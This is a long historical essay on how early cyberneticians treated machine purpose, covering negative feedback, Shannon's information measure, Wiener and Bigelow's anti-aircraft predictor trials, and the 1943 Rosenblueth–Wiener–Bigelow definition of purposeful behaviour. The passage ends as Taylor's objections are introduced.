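# Machine purpose in early cybernetics and information theory, from Wiener's predictor to the learning programs of the 1950s

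## The problem of purpose, and the ideas of feedback and information

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues chose the name in 1947, from the Greek word for a steersman. Engineers, physiologists and mathematicians had already been working in the field for several years. Between about 1940 and 1960 they designed or built machines that forecast the paths of aircraft, found their way through mazes, played checkers, and restored their own stability when someone disturbed them. Each machine had a goal, meaning a state that its activity tended to bring about or maintain, regardless of who set it. The builders used these machines to argue about what a purpose is. Nearly every machine raises three questions: where its goal comes from, what it monitors and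 changes, and how its behaviour can be purposive (that is, can be described as directed toward a goal) and still be hard to predict.

### Why purpose was suspect

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by its purpose, and so by what it leads to, as when we say that a bird builds a nest in order to raise young. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to a Latin treatise of 1728 by the philosopher Christian Wolff, though the idea of a "final cause" goes back to Aristotle.

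By 1940 the idea had a poor reputation in science. The bird builds first and the young hatch later, so if the young are the cause of the building, the cause comes after its effect. Some nests stay empty, and then the supposed cause never exists at all. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave this backward causation as the chief reason why scientists had dropped teleology, and regretted that they had dropped the study of purpose along with it. Purpose and teleology were, in their words, "rather discredited at present". (Their paper grew out of Wiener's war work on anti-aircraft fire, as Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts.)

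In psychology, behaviourists held that a science of behaviour should keep to what an observer can record, the stimulus and the response, and many of them avoided talk of purposes, which nobody can observe directly. In biology, vitalists kept purpose by holding that living things contain some principle that physics does not cover, but most physiologists would not accept such a principle. Scientists therefore seemed to have to either add something to physics or give up purpose. A machine that plainly pursued a goal through ordinary causes alone would show that they had another option.

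### Negative feedback

The household thermostat is a machine of this kind, and Wiener (1948) used it as one of his first examples in *Cybernetics*. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The thermostat measures the room's temperature with a thermometer and compares it with the setting. The three-degree difference closes a switch, which starts the furnace, and the room warms. The thermometer registers the warming, so the difference shrinks, and when it reaches zero the switch opens and the furnace stops. Heat then leaks out through the walls, the room falls below 20 again, and the cycle repeats.

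The warm room that does not yet exist does none of the work here. The work is done by a dial setting and a thermometer reading, and both of those exist now. McCulloch and Pitts, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, made the same point in going over the history from Aristotle onwards: "The future does not operate to alter the present." (Warren McCulloch studied the organisation of the brain at the University of Illinois; Walter Pitts was a young logician who worked with him.)

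Engineers call this arrangement negative feedback. The device measures the difference between the present state and the goal, and uses that measurement to reduce the difference. A machine that steers itself to a target value or object in this way is a servomechanism. In positive feedback, the returning signal has the same sign as the original one and adds to it. If the thermostat were wired backwards, it would switch the furnace on in a room at 21 degrees, and the room would keep getting warmer until the furnace could heat it no further. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the electrical amplifier with feedback as their example of positive feedback, and pointed out that such feedback does not correct anything.

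A feedback loop needs a report of what has actually happened. Wiener illustrated this with a railway signal tower. The signalman pulls a lever to set a switch or raise a signal arm, but the switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent the arm. Each switch and signal therefore has a telltale in the tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman acts on that. A machine is self-monitoring if it uses signals about the results of its own activity to direct or alter that activity. A thermostat is about the simplest case, since it monitors only temperature and changes only the fuel supply.

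Feedback can also fail to correct an error, or make it grow. McCulloch and Pitts described this in terms of gain, the size of a disturbance after one trip round the loop compared with its size before. In a sluggish heating system, each correction may arrive late and overshoot. If the room starts 4 degrees too cold and the gain is one half, the error becomes 2 degrees too warm, then 1 too cold, then half a degree too warm, and dies away. With a gain of exactly one, the room swings 4 degrees either side of the setting for ever. With a gain of one and a half, the errors grow from 4 degrees to 6, 9 and 13.5, alternately cold and hot, until something breaks or the equipment reaches its limits. Engineers call this swinging "hunting". Wiener described it in a ship's steering engine, where too abrupt a correction sends the rudder past its mark, and the next sends it further past on the other side.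 Whether a feedback system reaches its goal therefore depends on the delays and on the strength of the correction.

Feedback was not new in 1940. James Watt's governor had regulated the speed of steam engines since the 1780s. Two balls hang on rods either side of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage closes the steam valve; when it slows, they drop and the valve opens. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published a mathematical theory of governors in 1868. McCulloch and Pitts called Watt's device the first teleological machine (they dated it to 1784, though most histories give 1788), and remarked that one trade after another had to rediscover the principle. Telephone engineers began using it in the 1930s, in amplifiers that fed part of their output back in reverse. Physiologists had found it in the body. Walter Cannon of Harvard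 showed how organisms hold many of their vital quantities constant, and called this homeostasis.

It is easy to say where the goal of a governor or a thermostat comes from, because somebody set it. McCulloch and Pitts sorted feedback devices partly on this basis. Some devices hold an internal quantity constant. In others, the servo devices, someone outside the loop can change the value that the system seeks. In the third group, which they called appetitive, the loop runs out through the surroundings and back, as it does when an animal goes after food. They admitted that the distinctions were "a bit arbitrary", and a thermostat fits all three groups, since it holds a quantity constant, has a dial for changing the target, and acts through the air of the room.

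### Shannon's measure of information

A feedback loop carries reports, and by the late 1940s there was a way to measure how much information a report contains. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which dealt with telegraphs and telephones. The practical problem was to reproduce at one place a message selected at another. An engineer designing a telegraph line cannot know which messages people will send, so the line has to work for every message they might select. Shannon's measure therefore depends on the number of possible messages and how likely each one is.

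If all the possibilities are equally likely, Shannon's measure is the logarithm of their number. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, short for "binary digit", a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. A relay with two positions stores one bit. Ten relays have 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, possible states and store ten bits. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols produces five bits per symbol, because 32 is 2 to the power 5. The logarithm makes the amounts add up as one would expect, so two punched cards hold twice as much as one.

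Usually the possibilities are not equally likely. For that case Shannon derived the formula

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible message and the sum runs over all of them. H is the average uncertainty before the message comes, and so the average amount that the message removes. For a fair coin each side has p = 1/2, the logarithm of 1/2 is −1, and H = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 bit. Now take a coin that falls heads 90 per cent of the time. Heads, being expected, removes only about 0.15 bit of uncertainty when it comes. Tails removes about 3.32 bits, but comes only one time in ten. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bit. A coin with two heads gives zero, since the result was never in doubt. Telegraphers had exploited the same fact long before anyone had the formula: in Morse code the commonest English letter, E, has the shortest symbol, a single dot.

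The measure takes no account of meaning. Shannon granted that messages usually refer to something, but called this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". If a general has agreed to telegraph either "attack" or "retreat", and both are equally likely, the telegram carries one bit, just as the fair coin does. In his companion essay in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver separated the accuracy of transmission from two further problems, whether the symbols convey the intended meaning and whether they affect the receiver's conduct as intended. Shannon's theory deals in the first place with accuracy alone. This is a serious gap for an argument about purpose, because a goal depends on what signals are about and what they lead to.

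### Control as a kind of communication

Wiener had also arrived at a statistical measure of information, while working on the problem of separating messages from noise in electrical filters. His unit was a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, which is Shannon's bit. In *Cybernetics*, he joined this measure to the theory of feedback. He and Julian Bigelow, his engineering partner during the war, had concluded that the problems of control and communication were inseparable because both depend on the message, whether it travels by wire, lever or nerve.

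The older view of machines focused on energy. Nineteenth-century physiologists had treated the body as a heat engine that burns sugar and fat, and engineers had judged a machine by how little fuel it wasted. Wiener granted that a control system might move a massive gun turret, but he held that its designer cares mainly about reproducing a signal accurately and much less about saving power. McCulloch and Pitts stated the point more directly: "It was information that went around the circuit." In a thermostat, the current through the switch carries far less energy than the furnace gives out, yet the switch makes the furnace's heat serve a goal.

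That sentence uses the word more loosely than Shannon did. An engineer can design a good thermostat without calculating H, and whether its loop settles or hunts depends on gain and delay. At this stage, the two theories shared the idea of a signal whose statistics matter. Wiener argued that a control device has to perform well over the whole range of inputs it is likely to meet, just as a telephone line has to carry whatever people may say into it. He added that such a device may store what it receives, and may even alter its own rules of operation in the light of past data, which he thought "not unlike the process of learning".

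### The Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

These ideas spread through small meetings as much as through print. In the United States the main ones were the conferences on cybernetics that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, held from March 1946 with McCulloch in the chair. The foundation planned to keep about twenty people from different fields together for two days of informal talks and meals. According to the chronology at Information Philosopher, a reference website, John von Neumann spoke on digital computers at the opening session, followed by Wiener on self-regulating machines and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on purposive behaviour. The core group also included the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. The organisers had trouble naming the subject. They added "Teleological Mechanisms" to the title for the second meeting, in October 1946, and dropped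 it a year later. The geneticist Max Delbrück, a guest in 1948, later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

The British counterpart was the Ratio Club, a dining club of twenty-one mostly young neurophysiologists, engineers and mathematicians that the neurologist John Bates founded in London. It first met in September 1949, with McCulloch as the opening speaker. Its members included the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, the brain researcher W. Grey Walter, the physicist Donald MacKay and the mathematician Alan Turing. *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians* (Husbands and Holland, 2012) quotes the letter in which Bates proposed the club to Walter and wrote that he knew about fifteen people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared".

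The claim has some basis, though the man who made it was recruiting for a club and may have exaggerated. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik had argued in a 1943 book that the mind is a kind of machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. A number of British biologists had also learned electronics through wartime work on radar. When Walter met the American group in 1946, he reported that they were thinking much as Craik had, "but with much less sparkle and humour". Husbands and Holland judge that the British work developed in parallel and, at first, largely independently. By 1949 it was less independent, since Walter had visited the Americans and another member of the club, the engineer John Westcott, had spent a year at MIT working with Wiener.

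### Three kinds of unpredictability

Anyone can predict that a thermostat will keep a room near 20 degrees, but hardly anyone could predict the minute the furnace will next come on, because that depends on the wind and on who leaves the door open. People on both sides of the Atlantic emphasized that their machines could surprise them, but such surprises can have quite different sources.

The machine may be determinate, meaning that its present state and input fix its next state, and still be hard to predict because its behavior depends so heavily on its surroundings. Wiener illustrated this kind of difficulty by comparing astronomy with weather forecasting. The planets and the air obey the same laws of motion, but the planets are few and far apart, so astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead. The air consists of an enormous number of particles pushing on one another, and all the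 weather stations on earth together would not supply a billionth of the data that an exact forecast needs. A simple machine moving around a complicated room presents a similar problem. Its builder may know every wire in it and still not know where it will be in a minute, though with a full enough record of its inputs he could explain every turn afterwards.

A machine may also contain a random element put there on purpose. The extreme case is a roulette wheel, which Rosenblueth and colleagues described as "designed precisely for purposelessness". Shannon made randomness one part of a larger procedure, using a book of random numbers and a table of letter frequencies to compose strings of letters with some of the statistics of English. Nobody could tell the next letter from the procedure alone, but the uncertainty came only from the random numbers, so anyone with the same page of them could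 reproduce the whole string.

The strongest claim is that behaviour is unpredictable in principle, however much information is available. Wiener's example in *Cybernetics* is quantum mechanics, in which the whole past of a system fixes only the distribution of its possible futures. Establishing such a claim requires an argument about what anyone could possibly know. Failed forecasts are not enough, because they could also result from an intricate machine or one with a hidden random source. The claim also does not settle anything about purpose. Wiener warned that the chance of the quantum physicist "is not the ethical freedom of the Augustinian", and he thought the new mechanics just as mechanistic as the old.

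## Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor, 1940 to 1943

An anti-aircraft shell fired at long range in 1940 took twenty seconds or more to reach its target. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers more than a mile in that time, so a gunner who aimed directly at the aircraft was bound to miss. He had to aim at where it would be when the shell arrived, but the pilot could turn in the meantime. Masani (1990), in *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*, recounts that German air superiority over England had made this a pressing military problem.

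On 20 September 1940, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, asking for "some corner of activity in which I may be of use" (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). By December Wiener had a contract from the National Defense Research Committee, which Bush had founded. Warren Weaver, who later wrote the companion essay to Shannon's theory, ran the committee's section on fire control, the aiming of guns at moving targets. According to Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Wiener then hired Bigelow, an electrical engineer who had worked for Sperry Gyroscope and IBM.

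The army's existing predictors assumed that the aircraft would fly straight. The simplest rule is to multiply its velocity by the shell's time of flight and add the result to its present position. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report to the committee, explained why even this is hard. Pilots can't hold a perfectly straight line through moving air, crews don't track them perfectly, and small errors grow with the prediction time. If the measured speed is wrong by 3 yards a second, the forecast for 20 seconds ahead is wrong by 60 yards, and Wiener counted a burst as a hit only within 40 yards. In its preface to the report, the committee added that if gunners ever became deadly against straight flight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight.

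### The least-squares forecast

Wiener's first idea was an electrical circuit that would shift a signal forward in time. No stable circuit can do this exactly, so he looked for approximations and tried them on Bush's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer for solving equations. He fed it paths made of straight segments. Circuits that forecast the segments well overshot enormously at every corner, while milder ones that could handle the corners hardly forecast at all. This was the steersman's problem of hunting again, and Wiener concluded that he could only look for the best compromise between accuracy and stability.

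To find the best compromise, he needed to know what aircraft usually do, so he treated the flight path as a signal and the tracking errors as noise, and looked for statistics that paths of the same general type might share. He relied on the autocorrelation. To calculate it, one multiplies each deviation from the average course by the deviation some seconds later, and averages the products over the whole record. Dividing by the average squared deviation gives a number r between −1 and 1. If r is near 1, an aircraft that is off to the left now will very probably still be off to the left after that interval. If r is near zero, its present deviation does not help predict the later one.

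He also needed a definition of "best", and chose the forecast with the smallest mean squared error. Suppose the present deviation is x, the variance of the deviations is σ², and the forecast is some fraction c of x. The mean squared error is then

σ²(1 − 2cr + c²)

which is smallest when c equals r, and the error variance that remains is σ²(1 − r²).

In an invented example, the correlation r is multiplied by 0.9 each second, so two seconds ahead it is 0.81. If the aircraft is now 100 yards left of its average course, the best forecast puts it 81 yards left, with an error variance of about 34 per cent of the total. Twenty seconds ahead, r has fallen to about 0.12. The best forecast is then 12 yards left, with an error variance of about 98.5 per cent, so a gunner would do almost as well if he ignored the reading. He would do much worse if he assumed that the aircraft would stay 100 yards left,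 because the error variance would be about 176 per cent. The least-squares method still helps at 20 seconds because it stops the gunner from relying on an outdated reading, but it cannot make the forecast accurate when past positions contain so little information about the future one.

In this invented case, only the latest reading matters. Real paths have more complicated correlations, so the forecast is a weighted sum of many past readings, with weights found by solving a set of simultaneous equations. Wiener set out the general theory in a restricted monograph of February 1942, which readers called the "Yellow Peril" for its yellow cover and difficult mathematics. While working on the theory, he learned that Andrei Kolmogorov had developed an essentially similar method in Russia.

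The aim of the project was to hit aircraft, and Wiener admitted that squared error was a poor measure of success. He pointed out that it gives enormous weight to the worst misses, though a shell that bursts 100 yards away is as useless as one that bursts a mile away. The committee objected in a footnote that this was too strong, since British data showed some fatal bursts at more than 400 feet. Squared error also rewards an improvement from 20 yards to 15, even though both are hits. Wiener kept the measure because he could minimise it mathematically and had found no manageable way to maximise the number of hits.

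### Pilot and gunner in the loop

A pilot trying to hold a course sees that he has drifted, moves the controls, waits for the aircraft to respond, and corrects again. This is negative feedback, and a servomechanism with the same delays would leave similar wobbles in its track. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison explains that Wiener did not need to separate the man from the machine. If the aircraft rocks from side to side every two seconds, the forecast is the same whether the cause is its design, clumsy handling or a regular gust. The gunner fits the same description, since he takes time to react, the gun takes time to turn, and the shell takes time to fly.

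Bigelow built an apparatus to produce such tracks in a laboratory. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second spot. The operator's control set the second spot's speed rather than its position, and another device deliberately gave his hand a false feel of what he was doing. Bigelow meant the task to be too hard for anyone, so that the operator would keep making and correcting errors. Potentiometers turned the gap between the two spots into a voltage. One pen recorded this voltage directly, and another recorded it after it passed through the predicting circuit.

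The circuit predicted the operator's movements well. Weaver and his colleagues saw a demonstration on 1 July 1942, and one of them, the Bell Laboratories engineer George Stibitz, tried the controls. In his memoir, quoted by Mindell, Stibitz wrote that it gave him "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver wondered "whether this is a useful miracle or a useless miracle". According to Galison, Wiener's circuit predicted no more than a couple of seconds ahead.

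How much the device learned is less clear. Najafi and Galison present it as starting with an empty record and learning the habits of a particular pilot, and Mindell describes a design that compared its earlier guesses with the actual path and reduced the error. Wiener's own report describes less learning. In the laboratory, the engineers set the circuit's constants from the autocorrelation of previous runs, and in the later trials they calculated the weights beforehand and kept them fixed. In those trials at least, the predictor monitored the path but did not adapt, and only people changed its rule.

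### The trials of 1942 and 1943

The committee wanted evidence from real flights. Wiener and Bigelow set off on a tour of military and research sites, so casually that Weaver filed a complaint under "innocents abroad". At Camp Davis in North Carolina, the Anti-Aircraft Board gave them records of two nominally level flights, courses 303 and 304. Course 303 curved noticeably more.

Wiener and Bigelow ran the trials on paper. Wiener forecast an aircraft's position 20 seconds ahead from its current position and its positions at each of the previous ten seconds. The main competing method was a "memory-point" method associated with Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, which draws a line from the aircraft's position ten seconds ago to its current position and extends it by twice that length. In a second trial, reported in a letter of January 1943, Wiener dropped the ten-second limit and used his statistics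 to correct the sideways errors of Bode's method. He also tested Bode's original version, which keeps the start of the course as its memory point.

| Trial and method | Hits, course 303 | Hits, course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942: statistical | 43 | 48 |
| December 1942: ten-second memory point | 41 | 53 |
| January 1943: fixed memory point | 6 | 35 |
| January 1943: ten-second memory point | 22 | 55 |
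| January 1943: memory point with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

The hit counts are comparable only within a trial, because the same ten-second method scored 41 hits on course 303 in one trial and 22 in the other.

In December the statistical forecast had a smaller mean squared error than the simple line on both courses, as Wiener had designed it to, though the difference on 304 was slight. On 303 it came closer to the aircraft 90 times out of 134, but it made only two more hits, and Wiener had calculated its weights from that same course. When he used the same weights on 304, the simple line made five more hits and was closer 57 per cent of the time. Over both courses, the simple line made 3 per cent more hits. The January version used statistics from both courses and still made only 72 hits to the simple line's 77. Wiener reported that he could easily find a statistical method to improve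 the score on either course separately, but not on both at once.

He thought the main reason was that an aircraft has a considerable chance of changing its pattern of flight in 20 seconds, whether or not the pilot intends it. Reworking the data from the last ten seconds cannot remove that uncertainty. The method would show its advantage at shorter times of flight, but there it would compete with light, rapid-firing guns whose crews could watch their tracer shells and correct by eye. He also found that the equipment already in use came much closer to the best obtainable than he had expected. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin, since it came from only two similar courses and assumed constant altitude. He wanted tens or hundreds of courses studied before anyone built the machine, and he recommended the study for the long term because he expected no great improvement in time for the war.

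The committee ended the project in January 1943. Mindell finds this slightly odd, because the work had cost little more than $30,000 and Weaver later ranked the theory of smoothing among the committee's outstanding contributions. He wonders whether Wiener's politics, his Jewish background or his dislike of secrecy counted against him, but notes that the surviving documents do not confirm any of this. The hit counts and Bigelow's own loss of faith in the method seem to me reason enough to end the project, given that the committee needed weapons quickly.

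Other engineers built the automatic guns that were used in combat. Guns aimed by Bell Laboratories' M-9 director, using a radar set and shells with miniature radars in their fuzes, shot down 1,286 German V-1 flying bombs between 17 July and 31 August 1944. The M-9 assumed level flight, and the V-1 flew straight and level because it had no pilot. In their 1985 account, *Antiaircraft Fire Control and the Emergence of Cybernetics*, Masani and the mathematician Ralph Phillips wrote that directors built on the principles they described achieved impressive results between 1942 and 1944, and that all later wartime filtering derived from Wiener's theory. Mindell calls the first claim misleading, since no electrical director reached the field before 1944 and engineers had designed the M-9 before Wiener had his result. He allows that the second may be true of the MIT Radiation Laboratory, where Phillips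 worked. Wiener's theory had its great influence on engineering after the war.

### Did cybernetics inherit an enemy?

Wiener and Bigelow took from the project the idea that feedback underlies purposeful action, which they published with Rosenblueth in 1943. Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that they also took from it a picture of the enemy as a calculating man merged with his aircraft. The defenders could neither see nor question this opponent, and could study only what went in and what came out, as engineers study a "black box" whose wiring they ignore. Galison distinguishes this enemy from the racial caricature of the Japanese in Allied propaganda and from the anonymous city far below a bomber.

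On Galison's account, Wiener then applied the same picture to the gunner on his own side, and after that to the human body and to intention in general. In Najafi and Galison's summary, "The enemy as human-machine black box becomes us as human-machine black box." To show how far Wiener generalised, Galison cites an exchange of November 1944 in which the psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener a list of fourteen mental capacities to reproduce with circuits. Galison thinks the experience of an inaccessible, calculating enemy deeply influenced cybernetics, though he does not claim that it could only have arisen this way.

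Scherffig (2009), in *The Human Being as a Servo*, replies that engineers had come to this view of people in a different way. During the 1920s and 1930s they learned to describe amplifiers and computing machines as chains of modules, each defined by its input and output, and some of these modules were people. In one MIT computer, two operators did the job of a servomechanism by following curves on a moving table by hand. Harold Hazen, who had worked on that machine, wrote to Weaver in May 1941 that fire-control engineers should study "the human being as a servo". He remarked that this made a man a robot, which he said a man is, or should be, in this work. Craik was studying British gunners in the same terms.

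The dates support this reply. Mindell finds that Wiener first mentioned the human operator as a feedback element in the spring of 1942, a year after Hazen's letter. On his tour, Wiener visited laboratories that were already testing operators for the committee. Mindell concludes that Wiener's syntheses were "inspired articulations of broad patterns in control more than new configurations". The operator Hazen treated as a servo was also on the engineers' own side, and anyone could have questioned him, so engineers did not need a hidden enemy to start treating people as black boxes.

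Wiener's own data weaken the link further, since they came from a person chasing a light in a laboratory and from test flights in North Carolina. By January 1943 he had told Weaver that the paths of planes taking deliberate evasive action at 10,000 feet or more curved too sharply to be worth predicting. His calculations then dealt only with a pilot trying to fly straight through bumpy air. Galison's account gives the enemy pilot too large a part in the origin of the human servomechanism, though it may still be right about what Wiener imagined and why he thought the idea important enough to found a science on.

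## The target-seeking torpedo and the 1943 definition of purpose

In January 1943, the month the committee ended the predictor project, Wiener and Bigelow published their idea about feedback and purpose in *Philosophy of Science*, with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth as first author. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* is seven pages long and has no equations. Its best-known example is a target-seeking torpedo. Margaret Mead later called the article "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview described in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. Engineers had used feedback for generations, but in Pickering's view the three men generalised it to a new extent by applying one analysis to servomechanisms, animals and people's intentional actions.

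### Judging by inputs and outputs

An object's output is any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input is any outside event that changes it. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a study "behavioristic" if it examines only the output and how the output relates to the input. A "functional" study examines the object's internal structure. Someone doing a behavioristic study of a torpedo would chart its track and the target ship's track without opening the casing.

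Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compared machines and organisms only by their behaviour, so that the large differences in their internal structure would not matter. Machines are mostly metal, while organisms are mostly proteins and other colloids. A television receiver, they wrote, is like an eye with a single cone that scans the picture point by point, about 20 million times a second, whereas a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods. They granted that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary and that no known organism rolls on wheels, but they had found no broad class of behaviour unique to organisms.

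The idea that purpose is a pattern in behaviour predates cybernetics. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025, doctoral dissertation, University of Toronto) traces it to philosophers and psychologists, many of them at Harvard, who wanted a behaviourism that included purpose. Edwin Holt held that an animal's purpose is a constant relation between what it does and some object outside it. Ralph Barton Perry discussed self-regulating devices such as the thermostat in 1917, and doubted that they had purposes in the full sense, because nothing in them selects an act as a means to an end. Wiener had attended seminars by both men as a graduate student, though Nahas calls the evidence of their influence limited. Wiener did not see himself as their follower, and in 1942 he wrote to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior".

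### The divisions of behaviour

The classification is a series of two-way divisions, and each division sorts only the behaviour that the one before it kept.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy of its output? | Active: torpedo, snake, cat | Passive: thrown stone, soaring bird |
| Can one interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: torpedo, snake, cat | Purposeless, or random: roulette wheel, clock |
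| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is going on? | Feedback, or teleological: torpedo, amoeba, cat | Non-feedback: striking snake |
| Does the behaviour extrapolate the path of the goal? | Predictive: cat | Non-predictive: amoeba |

An active object may have stored its energy long before it acts, as a torpedo does in its fuel or batteries. A roulette wheel is passive by this test because somebody has to spin it, so it should have been excluded at the first division, between active and passive objects. Rosenblueth and colleagues still used it as their example of a machine without a purpose.

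Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock has no such final condition, because its hands pass through midnight exactly as they pass through every other minute. The scheme classed behavior without a goal as "random", an odd label for something as regular as a clock, but it had no other class for it. A gun did not qualify as purposeful either. A soldier can use it to hit something, but he can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works. It is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, and they called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

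The third division depends on whether behavior can be corrected on the way to its target. A torpedo that steers by sound might have a microphone on each side of its nose. When the ship's propellers are louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equal on both sides, and if the ship changes course, the torpedo turns again. A snake cannot correct its strike at a frog this way, because the strike is so fast that nerve impulses from the eye would probably not reach the muscles in time.

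Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then described a class of purposeful behaviour without any. Nahas suggests that they had two ideas of feedback in mind: a signal from the frog starts the snake's strike, while signals from the ship guide the torpedo throughout. That distinction accounts for the snake, but not for their other example, a machine that someone sets to run into a lamp although the machine cannot detect light. The machine never gets a signal from the lamp; only the person who aimed it does. It is hard to see how this machine differs from the gun, which they had just classed as purposeless.

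The last division separates the amoeba, which only follows the source it reacts to, from the cat, which runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Predicting a path requires information about time and at least one direction in space. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because scent gives it information only about where something is. The torpedo could be of either type. If it always steers at the ship's present position, it may end up chasing the stern, so a better design would steer for a point ahead of the ship.

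Prediction also comes in orders. A cat chasing a mouse predicts only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target, like an anti-aircraft gunner, must predict the paths of both the target and the projectile. Using a sling or a bow requires a higher order of prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that rats and dogs could not manage the third or fourth order, and that this limit might partly explain the gap between people and other mammals. They offered no experiments to support this, and the orders are hard to count, since it is unclear how many separate things an archer predicts.

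They accepted that behaviour could equally be divided in other ways, such as by whether output is proportional to input. Each division, they said, arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves a shapeless remainder. They preferred their own scheme because it singled out predictive behaviour, which they hoped would suggest increasingly complex tests of what organisms can do.

### Over-correction and the cerebellum

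A target-seeking machine can miss its goal altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined one that steers towards a moving light and overshoots it. The light then acts on the machine more strongly from the other side and turns it back harder, so the swings can grow.

A simple loop shows when this happens. Let the error be the torpedo's distance to one side of the line it should be on, with a minus sign for the other side, and let each correction subtract k times the error. Then

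new error = (1 − k) × old error

and the outcome depends entirely on k. From a starting error of 8 metres:

| k | Next errors, in metres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1 | Approaches from one side |
| 1.5 | −4, 2, −1 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | −8, 8, −8 | Swings for ever |
| 2.5 | −12, 18, −27 | Swings wider each time |

The error dies away for any k between 0 and 2. The size of 1 − k is the loop's gain, so a k of 2.5 matches the heating system whose errors grew by half on every trip round the loop. Every correction in the table is towards the line, but the machine in the last row gets steadily further from its goal because its corrections are too large.

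Delay has a similar effect. If the torpedo takes a second to respond to its rudder and swings from left to right and back every two seconds, a correction for being too far left takes effect when the torpedo is already on the right, and pushes it further right. With a swing of twenty seconds, the same delay would do much less harm. This is what Rosenblueth and colleagues meant when they wrote that badly damped feedback becomes positive "for certain frequencies of oscillation".

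Wiener and Bigelow had asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot in this way when they try to pick up a pencil, and then swing uncontrollably. He answered at once that doctors knew the condition as purpose tremor and often connected it with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient shows no obvious trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

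The hypothesis was a good one, but it came from comparing behaviour alone, and similar outputs don't show that the same process causes both. In a 1945 paper that Nahas quotes, Rosenblueth and Wiener acknowledged that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. To find out what the cerebellum does, someone had to study it functionally, by looking inside. The comparison does help explain how an action can fail and still be purposeful, because the patient is still trying to drink and his errors still control his movements.

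### "May be interpreted"

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They did not say who does the interpreting or what would make an interpretation wrong. They conceded that readers might find these words too vague to be useful, and later called the definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept of purpose because they thought it useful.

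Their defence began with voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to his mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. Once he has what they called the purpose, the movement follows by itself. Stimulating the motor area of the brain produces movements but no purpose, and they thought this was why physiologists had largely failed to explain voluntary action. They concluded that purpose in people is a physiological fact and not just an observer's interpretation. That may be right, but the evidence for it is a person's awareness of what he is choosing, and their own method allowed only inputs and outputs. The example also gives an observer no way to judge when a torpedo has a purpose.

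Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow hoped to make the term "teleological" more precise by restricting it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the error is the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This definition still depends on interpretation. An observer can calculate a torpedo's distance from the ship or from a passing whale, but these calculations don't show which distance is the error.

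An experiment can show that the torpedo's goal is the ship. The torpedo turns when the ship is moved but not when a quiet whale is moved, and it comes back towards the ship after being pushed off course. On this reading, a goal is a hypothesis that an observer can test by interfering, and some hypotheses will fail. This is the best defence of the phrase "may be interpreted", though Rosenblueth and colleagues did not propose such a test.

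The torpedo also shows why the concept of purpose is useful to an observer. Its track depends on every turn the ship makes, so nobody can draw it in advance without knowing what the captain will do. But someone who knows that the torpedo seeks the ship can say where it will probably end up. The torpedo can still be a determinate machine. Rosenblueth and colleagues insisted that teleological behaviour, in their sense, is the opposite of non-teleological behaviour, and that both are deterministic wherever determinism holds.

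### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, examined the definition clause by clause in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He thought this was needed because Wiener's *Cybernetics* had since drawn so much attention to the ideas in the definition.

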